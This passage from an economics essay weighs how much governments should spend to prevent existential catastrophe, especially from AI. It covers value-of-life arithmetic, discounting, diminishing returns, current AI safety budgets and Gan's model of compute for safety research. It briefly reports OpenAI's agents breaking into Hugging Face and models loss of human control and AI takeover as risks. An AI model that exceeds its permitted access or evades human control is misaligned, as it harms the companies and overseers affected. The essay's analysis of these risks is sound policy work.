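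Jones allows for this limit in his model by making each dollar matter more to people as they have fewer left. With his parameters, giving up a share *s* of a year's consumption causes a welfare loss of *s*/(1 − *s*), measured in years of consumption at the rate that applies to small sacrifices. The loss is about 0.01 for giving up 1% and 1 for giving up half, and it grows without limit as *s* approaches 100%. The most a person will give up is the share at which this loss equals the cut in risk multiplied by 180. The table applies the formula to four cuts in risk, leaving out growth and discounting.

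| Cut in the risk of death | Simple multiplication (years of consumption) | Most a person would pay within one year | Most a person would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.95 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 180 | 0.99 | 9.5 |

Simple multiplication is accurate for a 0.01% cut in risk. For a 1% cut, it overstates the payment by about a fifth if people have ten years to pay, and nearly threefold if they have one. For cuts of 10% or more, it is useless. Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses a cut of about 1 in 1,800 for each person, which is well within the range where multiplication works.

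In *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths* (2020), Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow found the same limit when they estimated how much Americans should be willing to give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They put it at 28% of a year's GDP if the disease killed 0.44% of people and 41% if it killed 0.81%, so a risk 1.8 times as high raised the payment by less than half. Multiplying 0.44% by 180 would have given 79%. Part of the gap arises because the victims were mostly old and had fewer years to lose. Extinction would kill people of all ages, so only the part caused by shrinking budgets applies to it.

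Wage studies also measure independent risks, such as one roofer's chance of falling, whereas extinction would kill everyone together. A 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die and the certainty that 3.4 million of them die in separate accidents both give each person a 1% risk of death. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $34 trillion in either case, but people may reasonably think one is worse than the other.

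### Is extinction worse than as many separate deaths?

Extinction would leave no one to grieve or to raise orphans, so in that one respect it would be a smaller loss than the same number of separate deaths. But most people want some things to outlast them, above all their children, and economists can learn little about what a worker would give to keep his family alive from what he is paid to risk his own life. The EPA acknowledges that people are often willing to pay more when a measure protects others too. People also fear some deaths more than others. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) for cancer than for accidents, and Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for nuclear winter and engineered plagues. On balance, a VSL taken from wages probably understates what people now alive would pay to prevent such a catastrophe.

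Even without extinction, nearly all of the 8 billion people alive today will die within about a century, and others will take their place. Extinction would make those deaths come early and leave no one to follow. The value of a statistical life (VSL) accounts for the early deaths but not for the loss of future generations.

The philosopher Derek Parfit isolated the second loss by comparing two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills 100%. After the first, the survivors could rebuild civilisation. Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though the second war kills only about 1% more people than the first. Thorstad repeats the comparison in *Guest Post*, on an Oxford ethics blog.

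Most people do not initially agree with him. In a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The survey therefore does not give a single figure for what the public believes.

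### Three scopes of concern

The narrowest valuation counts only people now alive, but it still includes most of the near-term benefit. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States averted a catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would be those of people alive in 2025.

Jones also counts the loss of one future generation. He assumes that this generation is as large as the present population and that each member counts twice as much as an average American today, since a newborn has about twice as much life ahead as a 40-year-old. This triples the total loss and, in his model, raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year.

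Counting every later generation makes the loss far larger. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny supposed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, for a total of 16 quadrillion life-years. If an asteroid had a one-in-a-million chance of ending this within the century and $20 billion halved that chance, the money would save 8 billion life-years in expectation, at $2.50 each. That is far cheaper than almost anything a health service buys. Shulman and Thornley object to applying a health service's threshold to a count that includes future generations, because the threshold comes from what people today will pay for their own lives. They argue that a government that funded everything meeting it on Matheny's count would soon spend more than its citizens would accept.

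Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) measures the loss in future lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives, over a million for every person now alive. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom treats this as a low estimate because it leaves out space settlement.

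In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that for the most important decisions, the best option is close to whichever one does most for the far future. Shulman and Thornley set out three premises of the best-known argument that future generations matter overwhelmingly: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives would be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. The third premise is the most contested. Some philosophers hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that a person who never exists misses nothing. They can still regret extinction for the sake of the people it kills, but they would not count the absence of future people as a further loss.

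### If later centuries are just as dangerous

David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as people alive today, but he disputes how large the future is likely to be. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think extinction is likely should usually place less value on preventing it than people who think it is unlikely, because a dangerous world probably has a short future even if it survives this century.

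The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose that every century humanity survives is equally valuable. If the risk of extinction is 20% in each century, getting through this one is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5 centuries. If the risk is 0.1% in each, the same sum is 1,000 centuries. A programme that lowers this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.005 centuries at the 20% risk level. At the 0.1% level, it eliminates this century's risk and gains one century, 200 times as much. At the 20% level, even removing all of this century's risk gains only 0.2 × 5, or one century.

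At today's population, five centuries still contain about twelve times as many life-years as the people now alive have left, which is a lot but far less than Bostrom's figure of a million.

Thorstad thinks the best defence of the larger numbers is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.1%, surviving this one is again worth 1,000 centuries. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whom Jones cites, suggest one reason to expect such a fall, which is that a society may reach dangerous technology before it is rich enough to spend properly on safety. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has too little support. It also supports the larger numbers only if the dangerous period is short. If the 20% risk lasted for another twenty centuries before it fell, surviving this one would be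 worth about 16 centuries.

In a second paper, on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad argues that the leading models inflate the value of prevention by leaving out important parameters, according to a forum *Summary*. One mistake is to confuse risk in a century with risk over the whole future. Suppose Bostrom's seemingly tiny millionth of a percentage point means a one-in-100-million chance that humanity lasts the full billion years. Even that chance would require the average risk over 10 million centuries to be no higher than about 0.00018% a century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%.

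The best reply is that the later risk is uncertain, and even a modest chance that it is low greatly raises the expected value of surviving. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. The paper also gives an example based on the economist Nicholas Stern's assumption of a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at a tenth of it 10,000. If the two rates are equally credible, the expected survival time is 5,500 years. A constant risk of 0.018% a year would give the same result, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The same reasoning applies to the time of perils hypothesis. If it has only a 10% chance of being right, and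 the risk otherwise stays at 20% a century, surviving this century is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5, or about 104 centuries. That is about 20 times what it is worth if the risk is certain to stay at 20%.

Thorstad shows that high present risk alone does not make prevention astronomically valuable, but his critics show that doubt about the time of perils does not reduce the value to five centuries. The critics' reply becomes less convincing as its numbers grow. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a future would outweigh every other consideration, and many people take this as a reason to distrust the method (the problem of fanaticism).

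### Discounting

Agencies mark down future benefits at a yearly discount rate. At 3%, preventing a $1 trillion loss ten years from now is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.03¹⁰ today, or about $744 billion.

| Yearly rate | $1 trillion lost in 10 years | $1 trillion lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820 billion | $138 billion |
| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion |

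Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a loss ten years away by less than half, but it cuts the value of a loss a century away 120-fold. Shulman and Thornley use 7%, the highest of the three rates, which reduces their $1.27 trillion to $646 billion. At 2% it would be $1.04 trillion. Their conclusion does not depend much on the rate because they consider only the next decade, but anyone who expects the danger late in the century has to justify a particular rate.

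The White House budget office lowered federal agencies' discount rate to 2% in November 2023, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. It rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The health department's values for 2026 again use 3% and 7%.

Discounting reduces the value of future lives by less if future people are richer and would pay more for safety. Kearsley raises the VSL by about 1.1% a year for this reason. If that continued for a century, lives worth $1 trillion at today's VSL would be worth about $3 trillion by then. Discounted to today, that would be $419 billion at a 2% rate, $158 billion at 3% and $3.5 billion at 7%.

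Agencies justify discounting by the return on other investments and by people's impatience. The first reason is sound for money. A government that invests $52 billion at 3% will have $1 trillion in a century, and might be able to buy more protection then than it could now. But it cannot use the fund to compensate anyone after an extinction, so waiting makes sense only if most of the danger is also far off. Impatience is a weaker reason. People may prefer their own pleasures sooner, but it does not follow that deaths matter less because they happen later. A 3% rate implies that one death today is as bad as 19 deaths a century from now, and a 7% rate raises that to 868.

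Any constant discount rate also makes the far future nearly irrelevant. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, spread evenly over a billion years, come to 10 million a year. Discounted at 2%, they are worth the same as 500 million lives today, a small fraction of the present population, and 86% of that value falls within the first century. *High risk, low reward* lists a reduced need for controversial forms of discounting as one consequence of its argument. A continuing risk of extinction is a reason to give distant centuries less weight, because they may never come, without treating a later death as less bad. But the effect is much smaller, since a 20% risk every century reduces the weight on the future by only about 0.2% a year.

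### Does the argument from future generations prove too much?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, but they think the argument from future generations is the wrong way to persuade them. If the loss of all later generations is given overwhelming weight, they argue, a government should accept extreme costs today for a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security and medical care. No democratic government could adopt such a policy and stay in office, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which limits spending to what citizens would be willing to pay.

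The largest estimates of future lives do imply too much spending if taken at face value. Cutting the risk by one in a billion would save 10 million of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives in expectation. If each life is worth $10 million, a government should be willing to pay $100 trillion for that reduction, about three times US GDP. But this result depends on giving full weight to a very long future. Jones's single extra generation only triples the loss, and a constant 20% risk each century would limit the future to about twelve times the life-years that people now alive have left. A government can therefore give future people some weight without having to spend several times GDP on a tiny reduction in risk.

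Cost-benefit analysis can also justify more spending than voters would accept. Shulman and Thornley's package costs less than $400 billion over ten years, or about 0.1% of US GDP a year, which a democracy could easily manage. Yet Jones, whose baseline gives no weight to future generations, arrives at 15.8% of GDP a year. He estimates that Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when evidence of the danger was all around them. The package is acceptable more because it is small than because of the method behind it.

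Shulman and Thornley add that stopping where cost-benefit analysis stops loses little, because the best measures come first and later ones overlap with them. In their illustration, engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk this decade. Safer research would halve it to 0.5%, and a network to detect new pathogens would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points. But anyone who accepts Bostrom's count would value that further reduction at 25 trillion lives, so the loss is large on the view they are answering. Their argument from feasibility is stronger, because a policy reduces no risk if no government will adopt it.

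Future generations have the most at stake but cannot vote, so someone else has to decide how much the future matters. Shulman and Thornley would leave that to present citizens, by adding to the analysis whatever they are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe. Advocates may try to persuade citizens to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to not pressing governments, even privately, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Spending an extra 1% of GDP for the sake of future generations would cost about $1,000 per person per year. Respondents in the extinction survey came to agree that extinction is uniquely bad after a sentence or two of prompting, but they did not have to pay anything.

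## Estimating how much risk the money would remove

A loss can be enormous and still justify no spending. If astronomers found that a nearby star was about to explode and sterilise the Earth, the expected loss would be as large as in any other extinction, but nobody could stop the explosion, so the budget for stopping it should be zero. A claim for money therefore depends on two more quantities. The removable share is the part of a risk that unlimited spending could eliminate, and the effectiveness of spending is how much of that removable risk a given sum eliminates:

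risk removed = total risk × removable share × effectiveness of the sum spent

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% over 50 years, unlimited money could eliminate 60% of that risk, and a particular budget would achieve half of that reduction. The budget would then lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Jones's model includes the effectiveness of spending as a parameter, but nobody has measured it for AI.

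Some of the risk from AI may remain however much anyone spends. Researchers might find a reliable way to control advanced systems, but a company or government in a hurry might ignore it. There may be no method that works on machines far more intelligent than the people supervising them. Some research can't be done until the systems it studies exist, and if those systems improve quickly, there may be too little time to use the results. An estimate of the budget's benefit should also leave out any risk that companies would remove anyway by making their own products controllable.

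### Why each extra dollar buys less

The first money in a field usually goes to the most promising projects and the best-suited people, so later money achieves less. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, argued that returns to research are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending adds about the same benefit.

His argument starts from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Suppose that researchers will solve a problem once total spending reaches some threshold, which could be anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold bands within that range, the chance of success after spending *z* is

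P(*z*) = log(*z* ÷ $100 million) ÷ log(10,000)

Each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 7.5.

| Total spent | Chance of a solution | Points gained per extra $1 billion since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25% | |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2.8 |
| $100 billion | 75% | 0.28 |
| $330 billion | 88% | 0.06 |

In the table, spending 1% of US GDP for one year raises the chance of a solution to 88%. The first $10 billion raises it to 50%, and the last $230 billion adds only 13 points. Anyone asking for the full sum has to show that those 13 points are worth $230 billion. If there is also an even chance that no amount of money would solve the problem, the removable share is 50% and every figure in the second and third columns halves.

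A real field contains many problems of different difficulty, and adding them together gives a smoother version of the same curve. But the curve is only an approximation, and it rises without limit, so it eventually gives probabilities above 100%. A very small field may have increasing returns at first, because the first laboratories and training courses make later work cheaper. The formula also leaves out how quickly the money is spent, so $100 billion spent in one year counts the same as $100 billion spent over twenty.

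If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Underestimating current spending by a factor of twenty therefore makes the next dollar look twenty times as valuable as it is.

### What the world spends on AI safety now

Published estimates of AI safety spending differ widely, largely because they count different things. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The post gives no source for the figure and doesn't say whether it includes companies' own research. If the figure is right, 1% of US GDP would be about 3,300 times the 2024 total.

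The computing power that one company uses for safety now probably costs more than that. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic found 6% to 12% of its computing resources went towards safety, depending on the type of research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Applying the percentages to the $5.93 billion gives about $360 million to $710 million in six months, or $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion a year, excluding salaries.

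This estimate is rough. The 6% comes from best-effort labels covering a single week, as the economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Ghaffary describes the work as "safety monitoring", and some of it may control problems in today's products while doing little to prevent extinction. The labs' publications are an even weaker guide to their spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen steadily, but suggests that this may simply be because the product teams are publishing more.

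| Spender | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The world, 2024 (Impatient_Longtermist) | Just over $100 million | AI safety, not defined further |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $360–710 million | Computing power for safety, calculated as above |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1 billion | Health, jobs, community programmes and AI safety together |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Grants to some 60 research projects |
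| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | One grant, to the non-profit Redwood Research |

Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is meant for AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes a plan that also funds disease research and help for workers. In 2024 the foundation paid out only $7.6 million in total, and its two named safety grants came to less than $2 million. Britain's Alignment Project funds grants in eight countries, and OpenAI provides £5.6 million of its £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

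The number of people working on AI safety provides a check on the $100 million figure. Stephen McAleese, who tallies organisations in the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on it full time, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and other non-technical work. They would cost $220 million a year at $200,000 each, or $550 million at $500,000 each including equipment, both well above $100 million.

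A reasonable guess is that the world spends about $2 billion a year, though the total could easily be half or twice that. If it is $2 billion, 1% of US GDP would be about 165 times current world spending. That sum is less startling when compared with AI investment. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic alone has signed up for roughly $800 billion of further computing capacity, which is more than two years of spending at 1% of US GDP.

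Much more charitable money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set when the company went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Coefficient Giving, one of the world's largest research-driven grantmakers, has given away about $4 billion in its history, judging by a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would triple current spending and still come to little more than 1% of Tegmark's figure for the United States.

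### What could a far larger budget buy?

Researchers would be the hardest thing to add quickly. At $500,000 each, $330 billion could employ 660,000 people, which is 600 times the number now working in AI safety and 33 times the number of AI researchers whom AI Impacts emailed for its latest survey. If a tenth of the researchers emailed moved into safety, the field would nearly triple, to about 3,100 people, and the newcomers would cost only about $1 billion a year.

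Computing power could use up more of the money. The budget would pay Anthropic's computing bill 18 times over, at its rate for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. A safety programme could therefore outbid other users for a great deal of capacity, although this would raise the price. Epoch AI also expects the leading labs' share to grow, which would leave less capacity to buy from anyone else.

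More computing power could partly make up for a shortage of people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project in which nine AI agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. At that price, $1 billion would pay for more than 55,000 such projects. But this project had a score to measure success, which many of the hardest questions in AI safety lack. People would still have to decide which of the 55,000 results to believe, perhaps with help from the kind of system under study.

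Some spending depends less on scarce researchers. Companies could protect their models from theft with better buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Governments could pay for more outside evaluation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI needed this kind of help and asked Redwood Research and one other group to investigate. Evaluators would have plenty to examine, since Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. A government could also offer prizes, which cost little unless someone succeeds. Prizes suit narrow problems with a clear test, but nobody has a test that proves a system is safe if it is more intelligent than its examiners.

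Within a few years, a programme of this kind might usefully spend tens of billions of dollars annually, mostly on computing power and security. It probably could not spend $330 billion in its first year without paying more for the same people and chips.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and hired researchers, who then applied for grants, and applications nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006. But the budget stopped growing after 2003, and inflation began to reduce its value. The share of research project applications that NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

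The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen reviewed the episode in 2009 and argued that the rapid rise and sudden halt had been especially hard on young researchers, and that funding should grow more steadily. The biophysicist Frederick Sachs looked for a matching rise in the number of American biomedical papers and found none. His result shows that a field can receive twice the money without producing visibly more work. It doesn't show that the money was wasted, because the number of papers is a poor measure of better health and some results take many years to appear.

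Higher pay is one reason. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that when the US government spends more on research, much of the increase goes into the wages of scientists already in the field, because new ones take years to train. He concluded that estimates that ignore this effect could overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30% to 50%. Higher wages eventually attract more people, but that doesn't help much if the danger is only a few years away.

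NIH's budget took five years to double. Growing AI safety spending from $2 billion to $330 billion would require more than seven doublings, or about 37 years at that pace. AI safety could probably grow faster, because it is small and can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning, whereas NIH already funded most academic medical research in the country. But even if its budget doubled every year, AI safety would take more than seven years to reach Tegmark's figure.

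The sudden halt could happen again, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after such a crash. That is true if valuations fall because AI has stopped improving, but they could also fall because competitors offer equally capable systems at lower prices. In that case the funding would disappear but the danger would remain.

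### Does safety research speed up AI?

Money for safety could make the problem worse if the research also produces more capable AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, and companies used it to turn raw language models into popular chatbots, whose success attracted more investment in AI. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

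Defenders of safety research usually reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions and would soon have found similar methods themselves. The research would then have sped up AI development by only a few months, while the safety benefit might last. This is plausible for commercially useful work, but it also means that companies would have paid for that work, which weakens the case for public funding. Public money is better spent on work with less commercial value, such as outside evaluation, protection against theft, and methods for detecting when a model is deceiving its developers.

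An estimate also has to compare the spillover with the benefit. If a project removes 2% of the risk but brings dangerous systems forward by a month, and losing that month of preparation adds 0.5%, the project is still worthwhile on balance. If the lost month adds 3%, the project is harmful however cheap it is. Spending more would not help in that case, because a larger version of the same project would do more harm.

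### Budgets set as a share of computing power

A budget stated in dollars can quickly become small relative to an industry that grows this fast, so some proposals reserve a share of AI companies' computing power or research spending. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. As worded, the pledge was for a fixed amount. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would equal only 1.25% of the total after four years.

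The pledge did not last even that long. OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team that was supposed to use the computing power. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. A company can promise a share of its computing power and then give the chips to a product team when a release is due.

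In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use would be about $4 billion a year at the rate for the first half of 2026, roughly three to six times what it appears to spend on safety now. If five companies each spent that much, the total would be $20 billion a year, or 6% of what 1% of US GDP would provide.

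A company could meet any such target by relabelling its work. Even in good faith, it is hard to decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, and a required share would give companies a reason to include borderline work. IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional rule instead, in which regulators would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research into safety or into new applications of existing AI. This avoids burdening companies while the risk is low, but someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

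### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 to estimate how much risk a larger share might remove. The model covers one lab during an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

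The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It has two parts. State risk accumulates every month that a system of a given capability is in use, and step risk comes with each advance to a more capable system. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

monthly danger = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−*S*)

Adding the monthly danger over the whole period gives the cumulative danger *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan assumes that at safety's starting share of computing power, 5%, half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when a lab studies models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so tripling that share to about 15% speeds up learning by only about 36%.

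Gan takes the starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. He lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If the lab uses this allowance to hold safety's share of its computing power at 14.8% throughout, the risk falls to 58%. If it starts with more than a third and gradually returns to 5%, the risk falls to 51%. Early research does more good because it protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are weaker. When Gan assumes a starting risk of 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. These figures come from an assumed scenario and are not estimates of the danger from AI.

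The cumulative danger *H* falls by just under half in both cases, although the probability falls by 24 percentage points in one and 11 in the other.

The next table shows how the returns diminish when the starting risk is 75%. It assumes that customers can use all the computing power that becomes available after the takeoff period.

| Value of services customers give up | Risk if all the extra safety computing comes from customers | Risk if the lab can also slow its capability research |
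|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

Sacrificing the first 11.5% removes 24 points. If all the extra computing comes from customers, the next 23% removes 15 points and the last 34.6% removes only 6.

Gan's main question is whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it also delays the better models and extra capacity that customers would get at the end of the takeoff period. Halving the research share delays that end by about four months. With the central assumptions and an 11.5% sacrifice, taking the computing power from customers is better if they could use more than 63.5% of it after the takeoff period. Each cut causes less delay when research starts with a larger share, and above a share of about 64%, research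 should give up the computing power no matter how much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put at least 73% of its computing costs outside paying customers, so Gan concludes that a lab like that should slow its capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

Gan assumes that safety research works, so his model is not evidence that it does. He sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another judgment from the AI Futures Project. Other assumptions give much worse results. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period, holding safety's share at 14.5% lowers the risk only from 99.98% to 99.25%. If safety research is weak, carries over only partly to more capable models and speeds up AI, the same share lowers the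 risk from 98.6% to 98.1%.

Spillover alone, where safety work also advances capability, reduces the benefit less in the model. With the other central assumptions unchanged, a 14.5% share still lowers the risk from 75% to 59%. A regulator who knew about the spillover in advance could lower it to about 53%, because faster progress gives customers better services sooner and allows more computing power to go into safety.

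The increase Gan studies is cheap compared with 1% of GDP. Moving ten percentage points of Anthropic's computing power into safety would cost about $1.8 billion a year at its spending rate for the first half of 2026. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and if costs grew as fast, the bill would reach about $14 billion a year after 18 months. A government could pay that for several labs at once, but the money would reduce the risk only if the labs gave up the chips and the research worked about as well as Gan assumes.

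## Calculating the budget

A government can calculate a budget from estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, the value of what it would destroy and the effect of spending. It can use these estimates to work out whether a particular programme is worth its cost, the most people would pay to eliminate the risk, or the best amount to spend. The answers can differ by trillions of dollars.

Suppose that spending could remove at most $20 trillion of expected loss. This is roughly the figure for the United States if everyone faces a 1% risk of death, half of the risk is removable and each life is valued at a little under $12 million. A programme that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of this loss is worthwhile, because it saves $2 trillion. Willingness to pay, the most people would give to remove the whole loss, is $20 trillion. The optimal budget is the amount at which the last dollar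 spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. It depends on how quickly spending reduces the loss, and may be several trillion dollars or zero.

The American judge Richard Posner used this kind of reasoning early on. Jones cites his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) for the argument that, given the value of life, people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid various existential risks.

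### Testing a single programme

Shulman and Thornley ask only whether one package of measures is worth its cost. Most of the money would go toward preventing pandemics. They take the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested over five years for preventing biological catastrophes and double it to cover ten years. A network to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens adds $122 billion, and a larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention adds $0.8 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI risk. The total is about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe.

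They expect this spending to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe within ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points. With their lowest value for a life and their highest discount rate, that reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, or 1.6 times the cost. Americans already alive receive about $517 billion of that benefit. With assumptions they find more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

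To reach the figure of 0.1 points, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They do not derive the figure from evidence about the individual measures. At their cautious values, the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so it would still pass the test if the true reduction in risk were a third smaller than they think.

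The pandemic measures are easier to justify than spending based on any forecast of extinction, because the argument for them relies on a disaster that has happened. By one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. But this also means that the package could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

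The AI spending needs to be justified separately, but a simple break-even calculation is enough for a sum this small. Using Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, the benefits of spending $10 billion equal the cost if the spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000.

By the same arithmetic, spending at Tegmark's figure would have to reduce risk much more to break even. Ten years at 1% of US GDP would cost $3.3 trillion, so the programme would have to lower the decade's risk by about 0.5 percentage points at the cautious values and 0.2 at the central ones. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI comes to about 1.05% a decade, so the programme would have to remove between a fifth and a half of that risk.

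A programme may pass on its average return and still be too big. If the first $500 billion did nearly all the good, the other $2.8 trillion could be a waste. A government that wants the best budget has to test each addition to the spending separately.

### The risk worth taking and the price of avoiding it

A government could also decide not to allow the technology at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. They imagine a planner who cares equally about everyone's welfare and has two options. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions, and the economy may grow by 30% a year or people may die out at once. The planner is indifferent when

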